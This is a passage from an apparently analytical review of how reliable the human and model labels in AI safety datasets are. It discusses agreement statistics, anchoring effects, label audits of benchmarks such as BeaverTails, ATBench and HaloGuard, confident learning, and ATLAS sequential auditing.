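Such a figure doesn't reflect errors that cancel out. If the 691 human labels were shuffled at random among the sentences, the divergence between the original and shuffled labels would be exactly 0, but only about one sentence in five would still have the right label.

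In the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, three classifiers flagged similar shares of the answers but often disagreed about which ones. Llama Guard flagged 14%, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that include ShieldGemma. When ShieldGemma is paired with either of the others, these figures imply that both flagged only about two fifths of the answers that at least one flagged. ShieldGemma flagged few answers about fraud and many about chemical weapons, so its differences from the other two mostly cancelled out in the total.

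The *HarmThoughts* team could run a much better test by having Claude label the 691 sentences that people have already labelled, keeping those sentences out of the examples in the prompt, and reporting the agreement for each label.

Wu and colleagues compared labels item by item when people relabelled 1,000 items from *TRACE*, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. For a safe-or-unsafe label, with 46% of traces unsafe as in the dataset, that kappa means people disagreed with about 8% of the labels. At that rate, they would disagree with the labels on about 400 of the 5,000 traces in *TRACE*.

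Annotators made five judgments about each item, but Wu and colleagues report only one kappa, 0.84. The annotators chose the attack strategy and the kind of harm, and labelled the safety of the request, the trace and the answer. If the kappa pools the three safety labels, agreement on traces could be noticeably lower than on requests and answers. For example, disagreement on 4% of requests, 6% of answers and 14% of traces would also average 8%. One would expect the most disagreement on traces, and they are the reason the dataset exists. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators could see the existing labels, or how often two annotators would have agreed with each other.

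### Setting the model beside a second person

A kappa of 0.84 between models and people is hard to interpret without the kappa between two people on the same items. If two people reach 0.85, the models are about as good as another person, but if they reach 0.95, the models are making mistakes that people don't make.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a defence against harmful conversations that unfold over several turns. Their project is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled the training conversations, and two graduate students independently labelled 200 of them under the same scheme. Annotators listed signs of manipulation, rated how plausible innocent and hostile readings of the user were, gave a risk score, and chose whether the model should answer, answer with caution or decline. Agreement on the signs of manipulation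 is the number of signs both annotators listed divided by the number at least one of them listed. The other rows are weighted kappas.

| Label | Person with person | Model with each person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of manipulation | 0.71 | 0.74 and 0.69 |
| Innocent reading (1 to 10) | 0.89 | 0.87 and 0.85 |
| Hostile reading (1 to 10) | 0.90 | 0.89 and 0.88 |
| Risk score (1 to 5) | 0.90 | 0.86 and 0.84 |
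| Action (three levels) | 0.92 | 0.82 and 0.81 |

Miah and colleagues conclude that the model's labels are comparable in quality to human ones. The first three rows support this, but for the action, the weighted disagreement between the model and a person is more than twice that between the two people. The action matters most because it determines whether the trained model helps or refuses.

They attribute the drop to how scores are converted into actions. A score of 3 leads to caution and a 4 to a refusal, so a one-point difference can change the action. But the same rule applied to the two students, who agreed slightly more on actions than on scores. When the students differed, they probably chose scores that lead to the same action, such as 4 and 5. The model's differences from the students seem to have changed the action more often.

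Measured agreement between a model's labels and human labels depends heavily on whether contested items are included. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could rely on WildGuard to recognise refusals. They collected answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, and three of them labelled each answer as a refusal or not. WildGuard matched their labels on 96.3% of the 401 answers where all three agreed, and matched the majority vote on 89.5% of all the answers.

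The two percentages imply that WildGuard matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 contested answers, which is worse than chance. In the published examples, the model asks for clarification, declines to give specific advice but offers general help, or corrects the premise of the question. WildGuard labels all of these as refusals. Joad and colleagues say that such answers are ambiguous, not systematic classifier errors. The answers are ambiguous, but WildGuard's treatment of them does look systematic. It agreed with the second annotator on 94.9% of answers, while each of the other two annotators agreed with that annotator on only 89.7%. WildGuard and the second annotator seem to have counted a broader range of answers as refusals.

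The 96.3% score is a good estimate of how well WildGuard does on clear cases, but its score is probably much lower on half-refusals and on traces that disclose something and then decline.

In the calibration behind SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues also dropped the responses that people were unsure about before measuring Llama Guard's accuracy. Llama Guard got 240 of the remaining 272 responses right, or 88.2%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 92%. If there had been 30 unsure responses and Llama Guard had matched the label on a third of them, as WildGuard did on the contested answers, its accuracy would have been 83%.

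Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard to select safe responses for SafeChain, so the relevant measure is how many of the responses it labeled safe were actually unsafe, not its overall accuracy. The 32 errors could all have been false alarms, which would only have discarded usable data, or all missed harms, which would have entered the training set.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, formalized the comparison between models and people. At least three people and the model label the same sample of items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the model and that person each match the remaining people. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and a significance test determines whether it beats the person left out. If it beats at least half of the people,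 it counts as an acceptable substitute.

The agreement figures that Joad and colleagues publish allow a rough version of this, using average agreement and leaving out the significance test.

| Person left out | That person's agreement with the other two | WildGuard's agreement with the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Second | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Third | 92.5% | 91.5% |

WildGuard is never more than about a point behind the annotator left out, so it would probably pass with any reasonable allowance. It stays this close despite losing most of the contested answers, because the left-out annotator sometimes loses those too. The result makes sense if WildGuard would replace a single annotator. It doesn't justify replacing a panel of three, because panel members can outvote each other's peculiarities, while three copies of WildGuard would all share the same one.

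The test can also mislead when harms are rare. In the mostly safe set described earlier, two annotators each marked 7 of 100 traces as unsafe and agreed with each other on 90. A program that labels every trace "safe" would agree with each annotator on 93. If three annotators behaved this way, the program would beat each of them on simple matching without detecting any harm. A team that uses the test for safety labels should therefore run it on a sample with plenty of unsafe items, or score the unsafe items separately.

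### When people see the model's label first

All of these comparisons depend on annotators forming their own opinions. Seeing the model's suggestion in a labelling tool can make annotators more likely to choose that label, an effect known as anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect human annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Annotators who saw the suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They felt more confident but did not work faster. When the researchers scored language models against the resulting labels, the models appeared more accurate.

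An invented example illustrates the last effect. A model mislabels 100 of 1,000 traces, and careful readers would catch all 100 if they labeled the traces without seeing the model's labels. When they can see those labels, they correct only 50. The team then reports that people agreed with 95% of the model's labels, though blind labeling would have given 90%, and the released data contain 50 wrong labels that count as human-verified.

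Anchoring on a suggested label is probably worse for traces than for short answers. An annotator who has to read 3,000 tokens to form an opinion has a strong reason to accept the suggestion, and a suggested "safe" removes the motive to search the middle of the text. Highlighting a passage could have the opposite effect by helping a tired reader find something easily missed.

To keep a model's label from biasing annotators' first judgments, a team can have them record their own labels before showing them the model's label and evidence, then save any change as a second entry. The team can use the first labels to measure agreement, while the revised labels may be better for training. The WildGuard team did something similar with WildGuardTest, adding GPT-4's labels only after people had voted.

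Blind checks are fairly easy to arrange. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled 1,200 responses for refusal without seeing each other's labels or the model judge's. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and they resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's.

### When the annotators use models themselves

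Hiding the suggested label doesn't help if the annotator consults a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowdworkers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. Safety annotators may be less tempted, because clicking a label is less work than writing a summary. But models have become far better and more widely used since then, and reading a long, unpleasant trace is a task people would like to hand over.

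When annotators copy a model's labels, their agreement with the model rises more than their agreement with each other. Suppose that people working alone agree with each other on 80% of items and with a certain model on 80%. If a third of them copy the model's labels, average agreement between people and the model rises to 87%, but agreement between people rises only to 82%, because two people's expected agreement increases only if both copy. The model then seems closer to people than they are to each other, and it would do well on the alternative annotator test. A model that really was better than a typical annotator would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove copying.

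Chatbot use is harder to detect in labels than in summaries, because a click has no writing style. A chatbot can also supply the quoted passages that Wu and colleagues required. Time records help a little, since someone who labels a 3,000-token trace in 20 seconds hasn't read it, whether or not they used a model. The *HarmThoughts* team banned AI tools in its screening test, which shows that the candidates it chose could do the work unaided, but not that they always did so afterwards. Chatbot use is probably less of a problem in small teams of experts who work together, like the three-person team behind the ReasoningShield test set, than among anonymous crowdworkers paid per item.

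## What audits find when the labels are checked again

In a label audit, reviewers recheck labels in a finished dataset that people already treat as correct. In two recent audits, reviewers changed 0.5% of the safe/unsafe labels in one dataset and nearly 15% in a sample from another. Much of that gap comes from how the auditors chose the items and which guideline they applied. None of the audits below covers a dataset made only of reasoning traces, though one covers records of AI agents that include the agents' reasoning.

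### Labelling a random sample again

A team can estimate how many labels are wrong by drawing items at random, hiding their labels and having people apply the guideline from scratch. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the result applies to the whole dataset, and hiding the original labels keeps them from influencing the new ones.

New annotators make mistakes too, so the rate at which their labels differ from the old ones can't be read as the old labels' error rate. Suppose 5% of the old safe/unsafe labels are wrong, and a new annotator is also wrong on 5% of items, independently. The two labels then differ on 9.5% of items, nearly twice the true error rate. Another judge has to settle each disagreement, ideally without knowing which label is the old one. Even then, the audit misses the 0.25% of items on which both labels are wrong, and it misses many more if old and new annotators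 tend to make the same mistakes.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare errors. If 300 randomly chosen "safe" labels are all correct, the error rate among "safe" labels could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 contains no errors about 5% of the time. In a dataset with 100,000 "safe" labels, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 unsafe items labeled "safe".

If a guideline has annotators judge the wrong thing, relabelling under the same guideline can't reveal it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, found a problem of this kind in data that developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses, then compared two responses and picked the more harmful one. The other became the preferred, "harmless"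 response. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 400 of the preferred conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random 10% of all 42,000 preferred conversations.

In the sample of preferred "harmless" conversations, 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so roughly 18,000 of all the preferred "harmless" conversations probably contain harmful responses.

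But 43.7% is not an error rate, because each label records only that one response was less harmful than another, which can be true when both are harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the crowdworkers' choices and asked whether the preferred response was acceptable in itself. If they had shown new crowdworkers the same pairs and instructions, they might have found high agreement and few errors, and the harmful responses would have gone unnoticed.

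### Reviewing labels with the old label in view

Auditors can work faster when they see the existing label, because they only have to decide whether the text supports it. That makes it practical to check every item. The risk is that the label anchors their judgment, since an auditor who starts from "unsafe" looks for evidence of harm and can usually find some. Schroeder and colleagues found anchoring when they showed annotators a model's suggestions.

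Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked their whole dataset, *ATBench*, in this way. It contains 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools, and it tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in them. A language model generated each record from a plan that specified whether the agent would behave safely. For unsafe records, the plan also specified where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Because the labels came from the plan, the audit had to check whether they matched the finished text. A language model screened the records for labels that didn't fit before people saw them.

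Five of the researchers then reviewed all 1,000 records. Two people independently checked each record and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five safe/unsafe labels, four of them from unsafe to safe. They changed the finer labels far more often, making 165 changes across 129 (26%) of the 497 records that the final dataset counts as unsafe.

In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records using the full definitions, apparently without seeing the final, corrected labels. The table compares how often reviewers changed a label with how often a student's label differed from the final one.

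| Kind of label | Changed in the full review | Students' labels that differed from the final label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk (8 categories) | 12.9% (64 of 497) | 15.3% (23 of 150) |
| How the agent failed (14 categories) | 13.5% (67 of 497) | 32.7% (49 of 150) |
| Resulting harm (10 categories) | 6.8% (34 of 497) | 15.3% (23 of 150) |

The students disagreed with a third of the failure labels after the reviewers had corrected them. Li, Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to close boundaries between categories, and they are probably right. An agent that sends money to the wrong account without asking has both acted without confirmation and trusted bad information, but the guideline allows only one main failure, so a student can choose the other one without the original label being wrong.

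But the reviewers faced the same overlapping categories and, because they could see the existing label, could accept any choice they found defensible. The review therefore counted labels that two informed readers could not defend. The students' results estimate how often another reader would have chosen a different label, which anyone training a classifier on these labels also needs to know. That estimate is uncertain by about ten points either way because it comes from 50 records.

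The safe/unsafe labels never had a comparable blind check, because all 50 records in the students' sample were unsafe. The review changed only five of 1,000 labels, which may well mean the labels were good, since the plan decided the outcome and the screening removed obvious failures. But the answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested on ATBench, differed from 236 of the final labels. If even a tenth of those answers were right, about 24 labels would still be wrong, nearly five times as many as the review corrected. Relabelling 200 records blind, half of them safe, would take little work and would show whether the reviewers missed that many.

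### Reviewing items where a classifier disagrees

Many teams can't reread every item, so they reread only those where a classifier's output differs from the label. The WildGuard team did this with GPT-4 for the WildGuardMix test set. Auditors find many errors per hour this way, because wrong labels are much more common among these items than among the rest, but they miss items where the classifier's output and the label are wrong in the same way.

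Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used the method in *CourtGuard* on 1,785 items sampled from eight safety benchmarks. In their system, two language-model agents argue over whether a response breaks a written policy, quoting the policy, and a third gives a verdict. When a verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, three human auditors reviewed the case, and the team changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

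The team reports changing 14.67% of the labels from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It doesn't give the counts, but the percentages match 22 of 150 and 39 of 270, where 150 and 270 are the full sample sizes. The denominators therefore include the items on which CourtGuard agreed with the label, which the auditors apparently never reread. Rereading them could only have increased the number of changes. The BeaverTails sample is also small. Even if it is representative, 22 changes in 150 are compatible with a rate of about 10% to 21% for the whole dataset.

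Suleymanov and colleagues say the audit focused on content that CourtGuard flagged and the benchmark didn't. Yet the number of "unsafe" labels across all eight samples fell from 817 to 799, so the auditors must have changed labels in both directions. One version of CourtGuard contradicted 262 of the original labels and 166 of the revised ones, which means that at least 96 labels changed, or 5.4% of all the items. Given the net drop of 18 unsafe labels, at least 57 changed from unsafe to safe and at least 39 from safe to unsafe. BeaverTails and ToxicChat account for 61 of the 96. XSTest, a set of researcher-written prompts that test for excessive refusals, seems to have needed no changes, because every classifier's score on it stayed the same.

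Requiring all three auditors to agree helps protect correct labels, but it leaves some wrong ones in place. If each auditor independently recognises 90% of real errors, all three recognise only 73% of them. If each also wrongly accepts 10% of CourtGuard's challenges to correct labels, all three accept only 0.1% of them. The auditors' judgments were probably not fully independent, since all three read the same argument for changing the label and no argument of equal length for keeping it.

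Some of the published corrections are convincing. BeaverTails labelled a short description of foxglove as unsafe, although it only explained that the plant has medical uses and is toxic in large amounts. Other corrections are doubtful. In one item from HarmBench, a test of attacks on safety training, a user asks where to find garages that strip stolen cars. The quoted part of the answer suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and asking at junkyards. The benchmark labelled the answer "safe", and the audit corrects this to "unsafe" on the grounds that it helps people trade in stolen goods, even though it refers the user to the police.

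The auditors also applied policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons rather than the original annotators' guidelines. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that a changed label doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong, although elsewhere they call the changes "label noise". In ToxicChat, for example, some items had no response. The original label described the user's message, but the auditors judged the response, and an empty response is harmless.

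### When the system supplies the standard

The choice of standard matters even more in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces two open-weight classifiers for user requests. The HaloGuard team rechecked 1,420 cases from its English benchmark tests in which the classifier contradicted the gold label. It judged each case against its own "constitution", a set of 46 written policies, and concluded that the gold label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the classifier was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and 41 were unclear.

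The team attributed 77% of the classifier's apparent misses of harmful requests to benchmark errors, but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Together with the total of 731 benchmark errors, these percentages imply roughly 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms, with benchmark errors in about 716 of the misses and 15 of the false alarms.

The team describes the standard for these judgments but not whether people, a language model or both made them. That omission would matter in any audit, but the standard is a bigger problem here because the team also used the constitution to generate the classifier's training data. Wherever the constitution is more permissive than a benchmark's guideline, the classifier learns to call a request safe even though it is labeled harmful in the benchmark, and a judge who applies the constitution agrees with the classifier. This could produce a high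 figure for misses even if the benchmark's annotators followed their guideline perfectly. It would also produce a low figure for false alarms, since a request labeled safe in a benchmark is rarely harmful under more permissive rules.

Some evidence suggests that the constitution is narrower than the benchmarks. The HaloGuard team explains that its classifier looks for requests for harmful help, so a message that only insults someone correctly scores near zero. But ToxicChat, one of the team's seven benchmarks, labels messages for toxicity. The team's own explanation is that cautious annotators mark borderline requests as harmful. Both explanations could be true, and the reported figures can't separate them.

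The 3% figure counts in the team's favour in one respect. A judge biased towards the classifier would have excused its false alarms too, but this one upheld nearly all of them as real errors. Several of the published examples also look like plain mistakes in the benchmarks, such as "harmful" labels on requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. A less obvious example is a Spanish query about how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook. The audit labels it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but an annotator thinking about the person in the photo could reasonably disagree.

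The team calls its corrected error rates conservative because it left unclear cases as errors and had reviewed only some of the failures (74% of the misses and 63% of the false alarms in one of the two test rounds). But it did not review the classifier's apparent successes, which can also involve wrong labels. Some of the false alarms were attack instructions wrapped in fiction, which the classifier had correctly flagged and annotators had wrongly labelled "safe". If the classifier also labels such a prompt "safe", its answer counts as correct and nobody rereads the prompt. Reviewing a random sample of the apparent successes would show how often this happens.

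Auditors who want to count annotators' mistakes should apply the guideline the annotators used. If they also want to know how well the labels fit a new policy, they can judge the same items again under that policy and report both numbers.

### Finding suspicious labels from the data itself

A team can find suspicious labels with a classifier trained on the dataset itself. In confident learning, a statistical method developed by Northcutt and colleagues, the auditor divides the dataset into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. The auditor then averages the classifier's confidence in each label over the items that carry it and uses that average as the label's threshold. An item is suspect when the classifier's confidence in a different label reaches that label's threshold.

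Suppose the classifier's average confidence is 0.9 on items labelled "safe" and 0.7 on items labelled "unsafe", and the method uses these averages as thresholds. If the classifier assigns a trace labelled "safe" a 0.75 chance of being unsafe, the method flags the label as a suspected error, because 0.75 is above the 0.7 threshold. It doesn't flag a trace labelled "unsafe" that has a 0.75 chance of being safe, because the threshold for "safe" is 0.9. Separate thresholds keep the method from overlooking a label to which the classifier always assigns low confidence. Counting the flagged traces for each pair of labels also gives a rough estimate of how often annotators mistake one label for the other.

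Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that widely used machine-learning benchmarks have an average label error rate of 3.3%. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2024), Zhu and colleagues applied a related method to safety data, comparing each text's label with the labels of similar texts. They found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets built from sources such as BeaverTails and Anthropic's harmless data.

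Both approaches work best on scattered mistakes, such as a tired annotator's misclick, because the surrounding data contradict them. They work badly on consistent mistakes, which are probably the kind that matters most for reasoning traces. If annotators label every trace that ends in a refusal "safe", a classifier trained on those labels will predict "safe" for such traces with high confidence, and the most similar traces will all carry the same wrong label, so neither method would flag the mistakes.

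The methods also flag correct labels on unusual items, such as examples of a rare kind of harm or traces that disclose something dangerous in one sentence out of a hundred. This can happen when the classifier was trained on few similar examples. If a team deletes every flagged item without reading it, the dataset becomes more consistent but loses some of its most useful items.

### Estimating the errors nobody looked for

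Suppose a classifier disagrees with 1,500 of the 10,000 labels in a dataset. People review all 1,500 and find that 40% of the labels are wrong, which is 600 errors. If the team stops there, it can report only that at least 6.0% of the dataset is wrong. If 2% of the other 8,500 labels are also wrong, that adds 170 errors, and the true rate is 7.7%:

error rate = (0.15 × 0.40) + (0.85 × 0.02) = 0.077

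The review of flagged items missed 22% of the errors in this case. If 5% of the unflagged labels had been wrong, it would have missed 41%, and the overall error rate would have been 10.3%. The results for the 1,500 flagged items would be the same in both cases, so the team can't tell the cases apart by studying those items more carefully. It has to relabel a random sample of the unflagged items, preferably blind.

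How many items to review from each group depends on the purpose of the audit. The table shows three ways to divide 2,000 reviews among the groups in this dataset, assuming the reviewers are always right.

| Items reviewed | Errors found | Margin of error for the total rate (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 drawn at random from the whole dataset | About 154 | ±1.0 points |
| All 1,500 flagged items and 500 random others | About 610 | ±1.0 points |
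| 764 random flagged items and 1,236 random others | About 330 | ±0.7 points |

A team that mainly wants to repair the dataset should review everything the classifier flagged. The 500 extra reviews also give it a usable estimate of the error rate with little extra work. A team that mainly wants to know the error rate should put most of its reviews into the unflagged items, even though nearly all of those labels will be correct. The split in the last row follows a standard rule in survey statistics, which gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors, or √(e(1 − e)) for an error rate e.

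The same reasoning applies to the CourtGuard audit. The version that contradicted 262 of the original labels matched the other 1,523. If 2% of those 1,523 labels were wrong, that would add about 30 errors to the 96 or more that the auditors corrected. A blind check of 300 of them would have given the team a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Audits that can stop early

The margins in the table hold only if the team fixes the number of reviews in advance. In practice, auditors check the results as they come in and stop when the estimate seems precise enough, or continue when they don't like it. If someone checks an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points as the data grow, it will exclude the true value at least once about 19% of the time, instead of 5%.

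A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, built so that, with the stated probability, every interval contains the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any point. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, which combines confidence sequences with a method for choosing which label to check next.

ATLAS first divides the items into groups, for instance by existing label and source. It predicts the error rate in each group and updates the prediction after every review. To choose the next item, it picks a group at random, favouring large groups with uncertain labels by the same size-times-standard-deviation rule, and then picks an item at random within the group. An expert checks the label. ATLAS then turns the finding into an estimate for the whole dataset:

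Z = current estimate + (M / (N × π)) × (finding − predicted error rate)

Here N is the number of items in the dataset, M is the number still unchecked in the chosen group, and π is the probability of choosing that group. The finding is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Dividing by π compensates for the auditor choosing some groups more often than their size justifies.

Suppose the current estimate for the dataset of 10,000 is 7.7% and the auditor picks the unflagged group, which has a 0.62 probability of being picked and a predicted error rate of 2%. If the label is right, Z is about 5%. If it is wrong, Z is about 142%. No single value of Z is a sensible error rate, but 98% of the labels in this group are right and 2% are wrong, so Z averages 7.7%. Lin and colleagues prove that the average equals the true rate even when the predictions are bad. Bad predictions only make Z vary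 more, so the audit takes longer.

The interval comes from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, one gambler bets that the findings will be higher than that rate implies, and another bets that they will be lower. If the rate is the true one, both games are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 44. At 95.5% confidence, ATLAS therefore rules out a rate once either gambler has multiplied the starting money by about 44. The interval is made up of the rates that have not been ruled out.

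In their main test, Lin and colleagues used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya whose species labels experts had already checked. ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier confidence-sequence method needed 4,021. The standard formula for a fixed sample gave 1,481, but it used the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

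ATLAS can also weight errors by their consequences. In the Kenyan data, the biodiversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after the experts' corrections, partly because recording a cow as a lion adds a rare species. For safety labels, an auditor could give full weight to an unsafe trace labelled "safe" and a tenth of that weight to a safe trace labelled "unsafe". ATLAS would then direct more reviews to labels where the more serious mistakes are likely.

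Lin and colleagues also tested ATLAS on photographs and on names in news text, but not on safety data, where the savings could be smaller. Errors in wildlife labels cluster by camera, so reviewing a few labels from one camera reveals a lot about that camera's other labels. Errors in safety labels might cluster by source dataset, by the model that wrote the trace or by how the model annotators voted, and an auditor could group items by any of these. If the errors are spread evenly across these groups, ATLAS would save little.

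ATLAS also treats the expert's answer as the truth, which is reasonable for identifying an animal in a photograph. But if three experts would split two to one on a trace, the verified label depends on who checks it. Like an agreement coefficient, the interval then applies only to the expert or panel that checked the labels.

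## Why careful annotators still disagree about safety

When three experts split two to one on a trace, the outvoted expert may have made a mistake. The split can also occur because the guideline has no rule for the case, the text leaves out something the experts needed to know, or the experts have different ideas of what counts as harm. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating these causes alike. They cite a study of annotation managers who took low agreement for carelessness and refused to pay large groups of workers, although disagreement on that scale usually points to unclear instructions or insufficient data.

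### Four causes and how to detect them

| Cause | Pattern in the labels | Check | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | Scattered; the same person often changes the label later | Same people label again after a break | Feedback, rest, more annotators per item |
| Unclear guideline | Concentrated at one boundary | Count disagreements by pair of labels and type of text | A new rule, tested on new items |
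| Missing context | Many "can't tell" answers | Show the missing text to some annotators | Supply the text or drop the item |
| Different values or experience | People repeat their own labels but differ from others | Compare agreement within and between groups | Decide whose judgment the label should represent |

A slip is a random mistake, such as skipping a paragraph or clicking the wrong button. People rarely repeat a slip, so a team can detect slips by having annotators label some items again once they have forgotten their first labels. Few teams do this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

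In one study, sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On the task closest to safety, recognising offensive language, two different people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and people contradicted their own earlier label 25.6% of the time. These rates would be equal if all the annotators had the same tendencies and only chance varied, so stable differences between people account for only about a fifth of the disagreement.

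That share may not carry over to other data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Carelessness alone would explain that much inconsistency only if each annotator had mislabeled about 15% of the items in each round, so some annotators probably changed their labels because they were torn.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate differences of opinion from ambiguous items by comparing how well annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. Two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes didn't predict the agreement figures. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Relabelling is a good test of whether a label is stable, but an unstable label could still have several causes.

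Asking annotators to explain their labels helps to find mistakes that look like differences of opinion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, explained each label, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations held up. Fewer items had more than one label after the annotators checked their own work, and fewer still after they checked each other's.

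An unclear guideline causes disagreements that cluster around one kind of case, while slips would be more scattered. For example, annotators might disagree on 20 of 100 traces, with 18 of those disagreements between "safe" and "potentially harmful" on traces that end in a refusal. The team can add a rule for such traces and have people label new ones. If the guideline was the problem, agreement should improve between those two labels and stay about the same elsewhere.

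Harvey and colleagues call missing context "impossibility" because no guideline could settle the label from the text alone. For example, a trace might discuss a high drug dose for a patient described in an attachment that the annotators can't see. Showing the attachment to half of the annotators would reveal whether it removes the disagreement. Giving annotators an "unsure" option also reveals such cases.

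Differences in values are harder to identify because they don't always follow the groups that researchers record. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts who judged AI safety disagreed according to their clinical philosophy rather than their demographics. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical method that can work without data on annotators' groups. It separates disagreement into the difficulty of the item, each annotator's general leaning, and the tendency of particular annotators to agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, also on relations between sentences, some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, which random slips wouldn't produce.

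### What 104 raters per conversation reveal

The best evidence on values and experience comes from conversations and images, not from reasoning traces. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. In the part they describe most fully, 123 people in the United States each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers balanced recruitment across age and ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

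Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" meant the reply was labelled unsafe. By this rule, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

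Random slips can't explain much of the disagreement between the experts and the crowd, since they mostly cancel out among 104 votes. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that the two groups have different expertise. The experts know the company's policies, while the crowd knows from experience what hurts people. This is a fair explanation, but it doesn't make their labels interchangeable. If a label is meant to record whether a reply breaks a policy, the experts are better placed to assign it.

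Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for causes in the same data. They described each conversation by features such as "the model changes the subject", then learned which combinations led each rater to choose "unsafe". They compared these rules with ones learned from the experts' labels and found three habits. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though their task was to judge the reply. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

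An annotator who judges the user's message has misunderstood the task, and relabelling wouldn't catch the error because the same rater would misunderstand the task again. Traces add more ways to make this mistake, since an annotator can confuse the trace with the request or the answer. The other two habits point to gaps in the guideline, which didn't settle whether changing the subject was an adequate response.

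Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. Millennials, unlike older raters, tended to object when the chatbot gently steered a user away from a claim that the Earth is flat. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, but less educated raters didn't. Each example is based on one conversation, and a search through many rules will turn up some differences by chance. The researchers don't claim that demographics cause these judgments.

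### Nigerian and Indian raters relabel a Western dataset

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three people from Nigeria and three from India relabel 1,095 short dialogues from DIASAFETY, a dataset that Western raters had first annotated. The share labelled unsafe rose from 46% to 88%. The published percentages imply that 475 of the 594 "safe" labels changed to "unsafe", while only 17 of the 501 "unsafe" labels changed to "safe".

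Ajayi and colleagues attribute the differences largely to culture. Classifiers had assigned the original labels in two of the five categories, and people had checked only 200 of those labels. This doesn't explain the shift, because it was at least as large in the other three categories, where the share of unsafe dialogues rose from 49% to 95%. The lenient voting rule, which counted a dialogue as unsafe if three of the six raters said so, doesn't explain it either. For 73% of the dialogues, a majority of raters in each country chose "unsafe".

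The raters clearly applied a stricter standard, but it is much less certain that they did so because of their countries. There were only six of them, and four lived outside their country of birth. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 among the Indian raters, 0.19 among the Nigerian raters and 0.32 among all six. If country were the main source of disagreement, both groups should have agreed more among themselves than all six did together, but the Nigerian raters agreed less.

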